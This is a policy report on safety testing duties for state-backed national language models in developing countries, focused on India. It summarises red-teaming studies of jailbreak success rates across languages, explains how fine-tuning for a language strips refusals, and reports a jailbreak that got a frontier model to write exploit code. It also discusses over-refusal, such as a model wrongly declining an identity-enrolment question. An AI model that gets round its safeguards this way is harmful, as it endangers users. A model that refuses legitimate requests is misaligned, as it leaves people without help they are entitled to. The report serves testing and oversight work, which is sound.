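# Safety testing duties for government-funded national language models in developing countries

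## What a state-backed language model is and what testing one involves

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, such as answers, translations, summaries or computer code. American and Chinese companies have developed almost all of the strongest ones. A state-backed model is one whose development a government supports with grants, subsidised computing, equity, a procurement contract or its own staff. Ministers and newspapers usually call it a sovereign model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects in all countries except the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Ten of those countries, including Cambodia,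 Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, were new to the index, and CNAS classes all ten as lower- or middle-income economies.

Most of the projects build data centres or other computing infrastructure. About a third develop or adapt a model, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and only these projects raise the question of safety testing. When a ministry uses a model to run a health line or a pensions website, the model's mistakes affect people who had no part in choosing it.

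### No agreed definition

A team at Seoul National University went through academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews to find out what people mean by a sovereign language model, and concluded that no universally accepted definition exists. For their own experiments, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, settled on three conditions:

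1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
2. The training data come from local sources, or the developer has selected them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developer or the government presents the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models.

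This definition does not require public funding. The team counts models from Mistral, a French company, and Alibaba, a Chinese one, largely because of how the companies describe and benchmark them. That is reasonable in a study of whether national models serve their users, but less useful to an official, who can attach a safety duty to a grant but not to a company's description of its model.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is stricter, including a project only if it has both a documented government instrument (a law, official strategy, agreement, contract or grant) and a material contribution, which for a model with a published budget means at least $250,000. The index excludes verbal endorsements and contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial access. Other definitions are much broader. Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025) defines the idea by four pillars (data, computing,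 models and norms), and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats each pillar as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) suggests that the vagueness has been politically useful because it lets a government rally support for very different policies under one word.

For the purposes of safety duties, a language model is state-backed if public money, computing or staff went into it, regardless of the language of its training data or how the minister describes it.

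### Who pays and who builds

The responsibilities fall on the funder (the public body that pays), the developer (which trains the model) and the deployer (which puts it to use). A government may fill more than one of these roles, and how it backs the model largely determines whom it can hold to a duty.

South Korea's science ministry gave grants towards A.X K1, a Korean model from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, which bought its own processors. A grant agreement binds the recipient, and the funder has the most leverage while instalments remain unpaid. India relies more on subsidised computing. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) lists Rs 246.72 crore (about Rs 2.47 billion) of computing support for the start-up Sarvam AI. Jain and Thakur, in a white paper from the office of the Indian government's principal scientific adviser,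 give the subsidised price as Rs 65 an hour for each graphics processor. A developer uses much of this support during training, before there is a finished model to test, so a funder that wants tests afterwards has to make them a condition of the original allocation.

A state can also back a model by owning shares in the developer. Saudi Arabia, for example, launched a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models. A state that owns shares can press for testing through the board for as long as it holds them, though it also stands to gain from an early launch. A procurement contract binds the supplier to the department that buys, usually for one product and one use, and places no obligation on anyone else who downloads the same model. The state can also develop a model itself. BharatGen, which is led by IIT Bombay, a public engineering institute, and has Rs 1,058.52 crore of Indian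 government support, comes close to this. When the funder and the developer are both part of the state, a contract between them is a weak check, so someone outside the project has to review the results.

Governments often spend small sums on these models. Lawfare records about $560,000 in disclosed government money for a Swedish model covering the Nordic languages, and $7.4 million for Taiwan's TAIDE models. Meeting a testing duty designed for a company with billions to spend would use up budgets of that size.

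How the developer builds the model matters as much as who pays. Training from scratch means that the developer's own training run sets all the parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Fine-tuning starts from somebody else's finished model and trains it further for a language or a task, for instance on a set of Thai questions with good answers. Continued pretraining is the same step on a much larger body of raw text. CNAS counted about 63 model projects by June 2026. Of these, 21 trained a model from scratch and 25 had disclosed an existing model as their base, which in 14 cases was Llama, from the American company Meta. That leaves something like 17 projects with no public information about what lies underneath. (CNAS elsewhere puts the from-scratch share at about 40 per cent, which would bring the number nearer to 13.)

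A developer who trains a model from scratch chooses the data and the safety training, and can answer for both. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the foreign company that made the base model is usually outside the funder's jurisdiction and has signed no agreement. Adding a language can undo safety training in the base model. Chae and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 than against Llama 3 itself. The local developer's duty therefore has to cover the whole resulting model, even though the developer may say, with some justification, that it only added a language. The funder also has to know which base model was used. This may be difficult in cases like Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, whose developers had direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly used a proprietary Chinese base model.

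### Why governments pay for them

Language is one reason. According to Chae and colleagues, English made up roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3. Jain and Thakur warn that relying only on foreign models leaves Indian languages and contexts under-represented in every service built on them. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, told a Bengaluru conference in November 2026 that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that he also conceded that models have become better in Indian languages, which weakens the case somewhat.

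Raghavan's larger complaint was about data. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said. He sells the alternative, but the worry extends well beyond his company. Chatham House describes growing concern, even among American allies, about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data stored in the US or abroad. This concern is more about where a model runs than who trained it. A department that runs a downloaded foreign model on its own servers also keeps its data at home, and CNAS finds that most countries understand sovereignty at this level as the ability to run, modify and govern a model domestically.

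The remaining reason is fear of losing access. In February 2026, CNAS (2026) described countries that were hedging against the possibility of Washington changing the rules, which it did four months later. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June it received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling Fable 5, and the less restricted Mythos 5, for all its customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it did this because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide had Fable 5 back on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions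 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The "Fable ban" reported in the Indian press was real, but it lasted less than three weeks and shut out Americans as well. In Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), Sarvam's chief executive called it "a good instigation" for people to recognise the need for sovereignty. The government had already approved all twelve of its funded projects before the ban, although a later Business Today article presented them as a response to it. Jain and Thakur record four projects in a first round of approvals and eight more in September 2025, nine months before the directive.

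The episode does seem to have changed India's next step. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, cites an Economic Times report that the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. In November officials said that they might tell critical departments, central and state, to avoid foreign frontier models altogether; Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) names defence and aerospace. That would depart from the usual practice, since *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that national models typically coexist with commercial and open-source ones, and that governments use them selectively. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, draws a different lesson, arguing that India lacks the computing power and the chip industry to match the frontier and should use the size of its market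 to bargain instead. If the officials go ahead, a critical department whose domestic model tests badly could no longer switch to a foreign one, which would make the test much more important.

### The vocabulary of testing

The American directive came after Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a public body that researches and tests AI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming its safeguards.

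A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of whether a model produces harmful, biased or dangerously wrong output, or has capabilities that could cause serious harm. One Indian benchmark, for example, checks models for stereotypes about 85 identity groups in India, and its makers ran it on 14 popular models. Because the questions stay the same, an auditor can compare one model with another, or this year's version with last year's. But a fixed list misses whatever its makers did not think to ask, so testers also need red-teaming.

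Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the intended harmful output. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak templates, for 750 attempts on each model. They report a rate of 15.6 per cent for the smaller Llama 3, which would correspond to 117 successes. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were used. The Seoul team used a single automated method and says that other methods might change the ranking. The rate also counts trivial and serious successes equally. Anthropic, which is drafting a severity scale with other companies, proposes to score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

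A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. For example, a model might decline to tell a citizen how to enrol for an identity number because the subject looks sensitive. Blocking more attacks can increase over-refusal. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report, and it stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

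Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model gives real help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. After the directive, Anthropic gave other models the exploit task from the Amazon report, and every model it tried, including several weaker ones, produced the same demonstration. This comparison matters more than one model's result alone, because help that anyone can already get elsewhere adds little risk.

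Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. SK Telecom's consortium released A.X K1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Nobody can switch off A.X K1 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of an order, because other people have copies on their own machines. Any test that might justify withholding an open-weight model therefore has to be done before its release.

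### Three kinds of duty

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no one can enforce, such as Anthropic's offer to give the US government early access to its most capable models. India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 work in much the same way for developers. They encourage benchmarks and point to transparency reports that could include red-teaming results, but Jain and Thakur make clear that the guidelines are not an AI law.

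A contract condition binds only the parties that sign the contract, and the funder can enforce it by withholding money, computing or further orders. India already sets such conditions for cloud companies, with procurement terms that cover data location, security, service levels and exit arrangements. A ministry could in principle add a safety test to such terms.

A statutory requirement applies to everyone the law describes, whether or not they took public money. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, for example, covers personal data in training sets. Statutes can also contain exemptions, however. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, but exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. A government that copied this exemption could exempt many of the models it paid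 for.

An official who wants to impose a testing duty should first look at what tests of national models have found and what other funders require. The decisions that follow have a fixed order, because each one limits the next. The official sets the level of testing according to who will use the model, what they will use it for, and whether its weights will be public. The next steps are to plan tests in the languages people will use, choose a tester who is independent enough of the developer, and find the money. Enforcement comes last, through a release gate and checks after release. Under a release gate, nobody may publish or deploy the model until the tester has run the stated tests and the funder has accepted the results. Although enforcement comes last, the clause that creates the gate has to be in the funding agreement before the first payment or the first hour of computing.

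## What safety tests of national models have found

Chae and colleagues, the Seoul team, ran what they believe was the first cross-national comparison of sovereign models. The safety tests covered nine models, including two American ones for reference. The 750 attempts were based on ten harmful requests about crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. The team also gave the models each request in plain form. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

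| Model | Developer | Plain requests that drew a harmful answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta, United States | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta, United States | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon 8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |
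| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden, Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

Each of the seven models from outside the United States failed at least twice as often as either of Meta's. Model size does not explain the gap, since Alibaba's larger model did far worse than its smaller one. A lack of documented safety measures does not explain it either. Chae and colleagues found none for the Thai and Nordic models, but Mistral had published some for Ministral 8B, which had the highest failure rate. A funder therefore cannot rely on a developer's description of its safety work instead of testing the model.

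The Thai and Nordic results matter most here because both developers used an approach common in national programmes. SCBX, a Thai financial group, and AI Sweden, a national research centre, trained Llama 3 8B further on local-language text. In the paper's discussion, the two adapted models' rates are roughly two to three times the original's, but the rates in the table come to 2.2 and 4.5 times. The Nordic model also gave harmful answers to half of the plain requests, which used no jailbreak.

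Meta publishes Llama 3 8B in a raw form and in a form trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Seoul team used the second as its baseline, but the paper does not record which form either developer started from. If AI Sweden began with the raw form, there were no refusals to lose, and the fault lies in a later stage that failed to add them. The starting form affects the remedy more than the duty to test, since the public gets the same model either way.

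The 750 attempts are also weaker evidence than 750 different requests would be, because one request that a model handles badly can produce dozens of failures. The paper's appendix lists the requests in English, so the test provides little evidence about how Typhoon responds to requests in Thai. All nine models date from 2024, and China and Thailand are the only developing countries with their own models in the study. The results still show that an adapted model can be much less safe than the model it came from, and that detecting the difference requires testing both.

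### Local models and local knowledge

Governments pay for these models partly because they expect them to know the country better than foreign models. Chae and colleagues tested this with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, drawn from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. A home model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o only in Chinese. On the Thai questions, Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent, the original Llama 3 8B 47.1 per cent and GPT-4o 72.7 per cent. On the Norwegian questions, the Nordic model scored 61.4 per cent, Llama 3 8B 62.4 per cent and GPT-4o 95 per cent. HyperClovaX, from the South Korean internet company Naver, scored 71.7 per cent in Korean, 16 points behind GPT-4o.

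Fifteen native speakers then rated open-ended answers from one to five without knowing which model had written them. The two Thai raters scored Typhoon at 3.0 for fluency and Llama 3 8B at 1.0, so the extra training did produce readable Thai. For fit with Thai culture, they scored Typhoon at 3.0 and Llama 3 8B at 3.5, but a half-point gap means little with two raters. The Norwegian gap in cultural fit is harder to dismiss, with GPT-4o at 5.0 and the Nordic model at 1.8.

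Poor local knowledge becomes a safety problem once a ministry uses the model. Users will probably distrust a garbled answer about a pension rule or a dose of medicine, but a wrong answer in fluent language looks reliable. The Thai results suggest that local training can improve fluency without improving knowledge. A safety evaluation of a public-service model therefore has to include factual questions about the service.

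### Tests in Indian languages

Two teams published tests in 2026 that included models from Sarvam AI, the Indian start-up that receives computing support from IndiaAI. Neither team links the Sarvam model it tested to that support, but both sets of tests show how a national developer's models compare with foreign ones in the languages it specialises in.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models on about 45,000 prompts each, in 12 South Asian languages. Its headline figure is a "jailbreak success rate" of 96 per cent for Sarvam 1 and 51 per cent for GPT-4o. This rate measures how adversarial instructions affect a model's decision to comply, not how often the model produces harmful output. The test wraps harmless tasks, based on Wikipedia passages, in adversarial instructions, and a model "fails" when it does the task instead of refusing. In the part of the test where models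 could answer freely, every model had a success rate of at least 93 per cent, as one would expect of programs built to do harmless tasks.

A smaller set of 1,800 openly harmful requests is more informative. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri searched the answers automatically for dangerous terms and found them in 39 per cent of Sarvam 1's answers, 12 per cent of an older Qwen model's and about 2 per cent or less of the other ten models'. When the models could answer freely, Sarvam 1 and the Qwen model tied at 15 per cent, but that version of the test had only 60 harmful requests, so 15 per cent is nine answers for each model.

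The Sarvam model in this test, Sarvam 1, was a base model, meaning that it had learned to continue a piece of text but its developer had not yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse. It produced the required answer format less than a fifth of the time, and an automatic word search may also have caught answers that merely repeated the request. The 39 per cent figure therefore cannot show how a finished Sarvam chat service would behave, though it does show the state of the base model. A ministry or start-up that builds a service on a base model has to add the refusals itself, and a funder that pays for the release of a base model should expect some users to skip that step.

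Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, tested a later model, Sarvam-M, which does follow instructions. They used another language model to rewrite 300 harmful questions in six persuasive ways each, then used Google Translate to translate these into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, producing 7,200 prompts. Sarvam-M gave a harmful answer 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 73.9 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 77.7 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Sarvam-M did no better than Llama despite having 24 billion parameters, at least three times as many as any of the others. It refused outright in 18.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the other three.

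These rates are probably somewhat too high. A Google model scored the answers, and in a sample of 400 it rated 73 per cent as harmful, while human reviewers rated 67 per cent as harmful. But each attack was a single message, and a determined user can keep trying.

The breakdown by subject may be more useful to a ministry than the averages. The five models resisted hate speech best, with attacks succeeding 39 to 50 per cent of the time depending on the language. Attacks about high-risk government decisions succeeded 65 to 82 per cent of the time. Mondal and colleagues suggest that hate speech has clearer definitions and better-established guidelines, while questions about government are often indirect and depend on context. Testing a public-service model mainly for abusive language would therefore focus on the category these models already handle best.

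Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 66 per cent of the time in English, 72 per cent in Hindi and 59 per cent in Punjabi. The main problem seems to be that the models' refusals are easy to overcome in every language, and differences between languages are secondary. This complicates the common view that models are safe in English and unsafe in other languages.

Bhatnagar argues for that account in *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), but the evidence is thin. The study measured how readily models complete a sentence with a stereotype, not whether they refuse a harmful request. The open models included TinyLlama and GPT-2, which are small and old, and none was an Indian national model. Average bias scores were 1.46 in Bengali, 1.40 in English and 1.30 in Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. Statistical tests comparing the same prompts across languages did put English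 lowest, but the overall effect of language was small (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Caste, gender and the overall score

Translated lists of general harms miss much of what causes offence or violence in a particular country. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) built a benchmark of 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health rumours and Indian politics, which native speakers translated into 12 languages. They tested ten mainstream models, none of them Indian, and used GPT-4o to classify the 60,000 answers. It labelled 18.7 per cent unsafe and another 18.4 per cent refusals.

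Only 12.8 per cent of the prompts received the same label in all 12 languages, so passing a test in Hindi does not establish that a model would pass it in Odia. Most pairs of languages probably agree much more often than that, because agreement across all 12 is a demanding standard. If the answer in each language independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12 per cent of the time.

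The Indian company Gnani.ai used this benchmark to test Evon, a model that it describes as sovereign. Evon is another adapted model. Gnani started with Nemotron 3 Nano, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, and trained it further in English and eight Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 86.5 per cent. The lowest scores were 70.26 per cent on gender and caste discrimination and 72.49 per cent on political manipulation. Evon scored 80.41 per cent on health misinformation, a category that matters for any medical helpline.

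Evon's overall score overstates its accuracy on harmful prompts, because about a third of the benchmark consists of harmless or ambiguous questions, on which it scored around 98 per cent. Across the seven harmful categories, weighted by their number of prompts, its accuracy was about 81 per cent. It got roughly 160 of the 540 prompts on gender and caste wrong. A funder that set a single overall pass mark of 85 per cent would have accepted the model.

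Gnani also ran BBQ, a test of social bias in which only some questions can be answered from the text provided. Evon's accuracy on those questions rose from 94.1 to 97.7 per cent. On the unanswerable ones, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 88.7 per cent and the bias score rose from 4.3 to 7.4. Raj and colleagues think the model had become more willing to commit to an answer, which helps when the text contains one but otherwise produces stereotypes. An official assessing a welfare claim with an incomplete file is also working from text that doesn't contain the answer.

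Gnani tested its own model, using one dataset and one set of generation settings. It deserves some credit for publishing the categories in which the model did poorly, but an outside tester could have chosen harder questions. For instance, *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports no known earlier test of whether a model would help with fraud against India's digital identity and payment systems.

All of these are laboratory studies. None examined a national model in use on a ministry's helpline or website, where complaints and corrections would reveal errors that prepared test questions miss. The studies show how a model responds when someone tries to get a bad answer from it, but not how often the public would get such answers.

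### How an adapted model loses its refusals

A developer who teaches a model Thai does not intend to change which requests it refuses. Chae and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even unintentionally. The Seoul results fit that finding but do not show the mechanism.

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning a model for a language can weaken its refusals is that refusing is a learned behaviour with no special protection. Developers typically add it late in training, by adjusting the same parameters that carry the model's grammar and facts. Fine-tuning for a language adjusts those parameters again to predict the new text. If that text contains no examples of refusals, the training does not correct changes that weaken them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points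 out that a few critical words, such as "I cannot answer", largely decide whether a whole reply is safe. Even a modest change in the probability of those words can therefore turn a refusal into an answer.

Evon is a well-measured example of the same kind of loss, though in the language of its answers rather than in refusals. Late in Evon's development, Gnani used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring covered mathematics, structured output, office tasks and multiple-choice questions, but did not reward answering in the user's language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent. The model could apparently still read the languages, because its accuracy when it answered in the right script roughly doubled, although Raj and colleagues warn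 that those answers are a self-selected group. Training that can remove something as visible as the language of the reply can presumably remove refusals too, and their loss would be much harder to notice in ordinary use.

Languages that the original safety training barely covered pose a separate problem. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), states that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. Developers write most of their examples of harmful requests and proper refusals in English. Whether this training carries over to Swahili, for example, depends on how closely the model connects a Swahili sentence with its English equivalent. If the connection is weak, the model may extract enough meaning to answer a harmful request without recognising that it should refuse.

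The size of the resulting gap is hard to predict. Qin and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on harmful requests in ten languages and found an average attack success rate of 21.7 per cent. The rate in Swahili was 94.9 per cent, and without Swahili the average would be about 13.5 per cent. Thai had a lower rate than Italian (9.5 per cent against 14.0 per cent) even though there is far more Italian text to train on, so ranking the two languages' risk by how much text they have online would have given the wrong order.

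### When poor comprehension looks like safety

A model that does not understand a harmful request cannot help with it. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, to distinguish this lack of understanding from caution. They gave six general-purpose models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half were new and dealt with Nigerian situations, such as false election claims and insults between ethnic groups. Two native speakers of each language scored every answer separately for harm, helpfulness and whether the model had understood the prompt.

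The models' refusal rates reached 69 per cent in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba. Harmful answers did not increase by as much, because most of the models often failed to understand the Yoruba prompts. The clearest example is Aya 101, which the Canadian company Cohere trained on 101 languages but which understood only 28 per cent of the Yoruba prompts. In English, which it handles better, its attack success rate was 60 per cent, the highest of the six models. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap between languages, with an attack success rate 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. In Pidgin, which is closer to English, up to half of a model's answers were harmful. Prompts about cultural stereotypes succeeded most often there, at 44 per cent.

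None of the six is an African national model, so the study cannot show how one would perform. It does show that a tester who counts only harmful answers will give a good mark to a model that has little command of the language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text for training models. Comprehension problems are therefore likely to persist for some time.

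Mondal and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in India. For one group of Punjabi requests, harmful answers rose from 69 to 82 per cent when the model replied in English, presumably because it writes better in English. Llama-3-Nanda, an adaptation of Llama 3 for Hindi, gave harmful answers to 68 per cent of Hindi attacks but only 26 per cent of Bengali ones. Weak Bengali may explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the judge classed 60 per cent of the Bengali answers as explicit refusals. Some of the caution may therefore have been real.

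A national programme aims to make its model better at the language, and as it succeeds, the accidental protection from the model's limited fluency disappears. A low attack success rate in an early version with poor Yoruba or Punjabi is therefore not a reason to skip the test on a later, more fluent version.

### Whether developers can repair the gap

A developer might accept these findings and still argue that money should go into fixing the models instead of testing them. Some repair methods are cheap enough for a small team.

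The standard way to make a model safer is to train it on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Qin and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 8B for comparison, with training data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In Bengali, the attack success rate fell from 22.2 to 8.9 per cent. Among languages outside the training data, the rate fell from 9.5 to 2.5 per cent in Thai, stayed at about 95 per cent in Swahili, and rose from 19.7 to 35.9 per cent in Javanese. The average fell from 21.7 to 17.1 per cent, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the increase in Javanese.

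Their own method, self-distillation, avoids writing safe answers in every language, which is expensive where few people can do the work. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both English and the target language and is told to reason in English, then reply in the target language. The student receives the request only in the target language. Training then moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. It gives the most weight to places where the teacher gives one word a high probability and the student gives that word a low one, which concentrates the training on the few words that decide whether the reply is a refusal.

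Qin and colleagues report that self-distillation made four models safer than existing methods did, that the benefit extended to languages outside the training data, and that the models kept their general abilities. The four were versions of Llama and Qwen, not national models. The method copies a model's English behaviour into other languages, so the model must already behave well in English. The Nordic model in the Seoul study gave harmful answers to half of the plain requests, so it would have had little safe behaviour to copy. A developer in that position would have to restore the model's English refusals first.

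Another approach is to add a filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes such a filter for Indian languages, which produced no over-refusals on XSTest, a set of safe but sensitive-sounding questions. A ministry can add a filter to its own service without retraining the model. But if the model's weights are open, anyone can download it and run it without the filter, so the filter protects only the users of that service.

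A fix also has to be in the version that people use. Gnani found a way to deal with Evon's tendency to answer in English. In an experimental version, it added a reward for using the right language and made some other changes, and the score on the Indian-language reading test rose from 36.5 to 50.4. In the version Gnani released, which lacked those changes, the score fell to 17.2. The experimental version lost 5.4 points in English, compared with 1.7 for the released one, which may have influenced the choice. A funder concerned mainly with people who read only Tamil or Telugu might have chosen the experimental version, but it would have needed both sets of results before the release.

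## What India requires of the models it funds

Gnani.ai, which released Evon, is one of the developers the Indian government supports. Whether it must show anyone its safety results before a release depends on the terms of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme the cabinet approved in March 2024. The mission's call for proposals does not specify any safety tests, and the national guidelines on AI are voluntary. The closest thing to a testing duty is an instruction that unnamed officials described to a newspaper in late 2025.

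The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through a division called IndiaAI. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists twelve supported model developers, including Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen. By July 2026 the mission was supporting 20 model proposals. Developers receive subsidised computing and some further funding. The committee describes the support as 40 per cent grant and 60 per cent equity, which the government takes at a later valuation round. The government's stake in Sarvam is reportedly 1 or 2 per cent, through instruments that convert into shares. The government is unlikely to use so small a stake to delay a launch, so the conditions attached to the funding matter more.

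Five sources could in principle oblige a funded developer to test its model.

| Source | Does it bind the developer? | Safety test it names | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals, January 2025 | Only through the funding agreement that follows | None | IndiaAI's expert panel, when it selects proposals |
| Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | No | None, though they suggest publishing red-teaming results | The public, competitors and regulators |
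| Ministry's bias instruction, December 2025 | Officials presented it as an order, with no stated penalty | "Stress testing", undefined | Nobody named |
| Information Technology Act and Rules | Yes, but how they apply to AI developers is unclear | None before release | Government, police and courts |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Yes, for personal data | None for the model's answers | Data Protection Board |

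### The funding terms

IndiaAI opened its call for proposals on 30 January 2025. The press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), lists "ethical compliance" among the selection criteria and explains it as complying with the two statutes in the table and having a strategy to reduce bias. Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reproduced a longer version of the call in English. Applicants had to set out measures for fairness, transparency and privacy, and a plan to maintain and evaluate the model over time. Neither version mentions red-teaming or harmful output. A criterion on industry benchmarks refers to fairness and robustness, but developers choose the benchmark.

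Safety does not seem to have weighed heavily in the selection. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, a notice for prospective applicants, omits ethics from its list of criteria, although the full call presumably took precedence. The panel was to assess each month's proposals within a month of receipt, and the call specified "aggressive but realistic" timelines. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* records 506 proposals. Many of the models did not exist yet, so the panel could judge them only on what applicants promised to do.

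The call lets the government require safety testing later. IndiaAI pays in instalments as developers reach milestones, and these could include a safety test. Successful applicants also sign funding or investment agreements, which may add conditions to those in the call. An auditor should therefore ask for the signed agreement first. If the agreement only repeats the call, a developer could satisfy it with a written plan for reducing bias, without running any tests.

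One of the call's terms may even remove an opportunity for testing. The developer keeps the intellectual property, but the government receives a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* quotes Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, as saying that the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good". A department that already holds a licence may not need a new procurement contract, where a buyer would normally require an acceptance test. Public services were part of the plan from the start. *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* reports that the government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build an open-source model for governance and access to public services.

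IndiaAI has run an acceptance test in a competition for software that reads government documents. It shortlisted ten teams, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and gave them encrypted access to representative public-sector documents. The teams had 17 days to return their results in a standard format. The Standing Committee reports that they would next demonstrate their software to an evaluation committee, and that pilots in public institutions might follow. The competition tested accuracy and not safety, but the procedure would also suit testing a language model on unfamiliar material before a public body relies on it.

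### The instruction to reduce bias

The bias instruction comes closer to a testing duty because it was directed at funded developers and covered the period before deployment. TelecomLive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*, which reposts an Economic Times story, quotes a MeitY official as saying that all the models being built "have been told to integrate stringent stress testing into their framework". The official said that caste, gender, food practices, regional and linguistic stereotypes, and ethnic and religious differences needed care. CIO Insider ran the headline *Govt Instructs IndiaAI Developers to Fix Bias Checks in AI Models* on 8 December 2025.

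The officials gave no pass mark, so the instruction as reported provides no way to tell whether Evon's 70 per cent on gender and caste discrimination is good enough. They also did not say who would review the results or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. The story mentions no written order.

The instruction is also narrow. A second official worried about "miscreants" feeding the models compromising prompts to "orchestrate a frenzy". That fear is reasonable where insulting a caste or religion can lead to violence, but it concerns what a model might be provoked into saying about a group. The attacks on Sarvam-M and similar models in Indian languages succeeded more often on high-risk government decisions than on hate speech. A developer could follow the instruction carefully and never test whether its model gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone commit benefit fraud.

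### The Governance Guidelines

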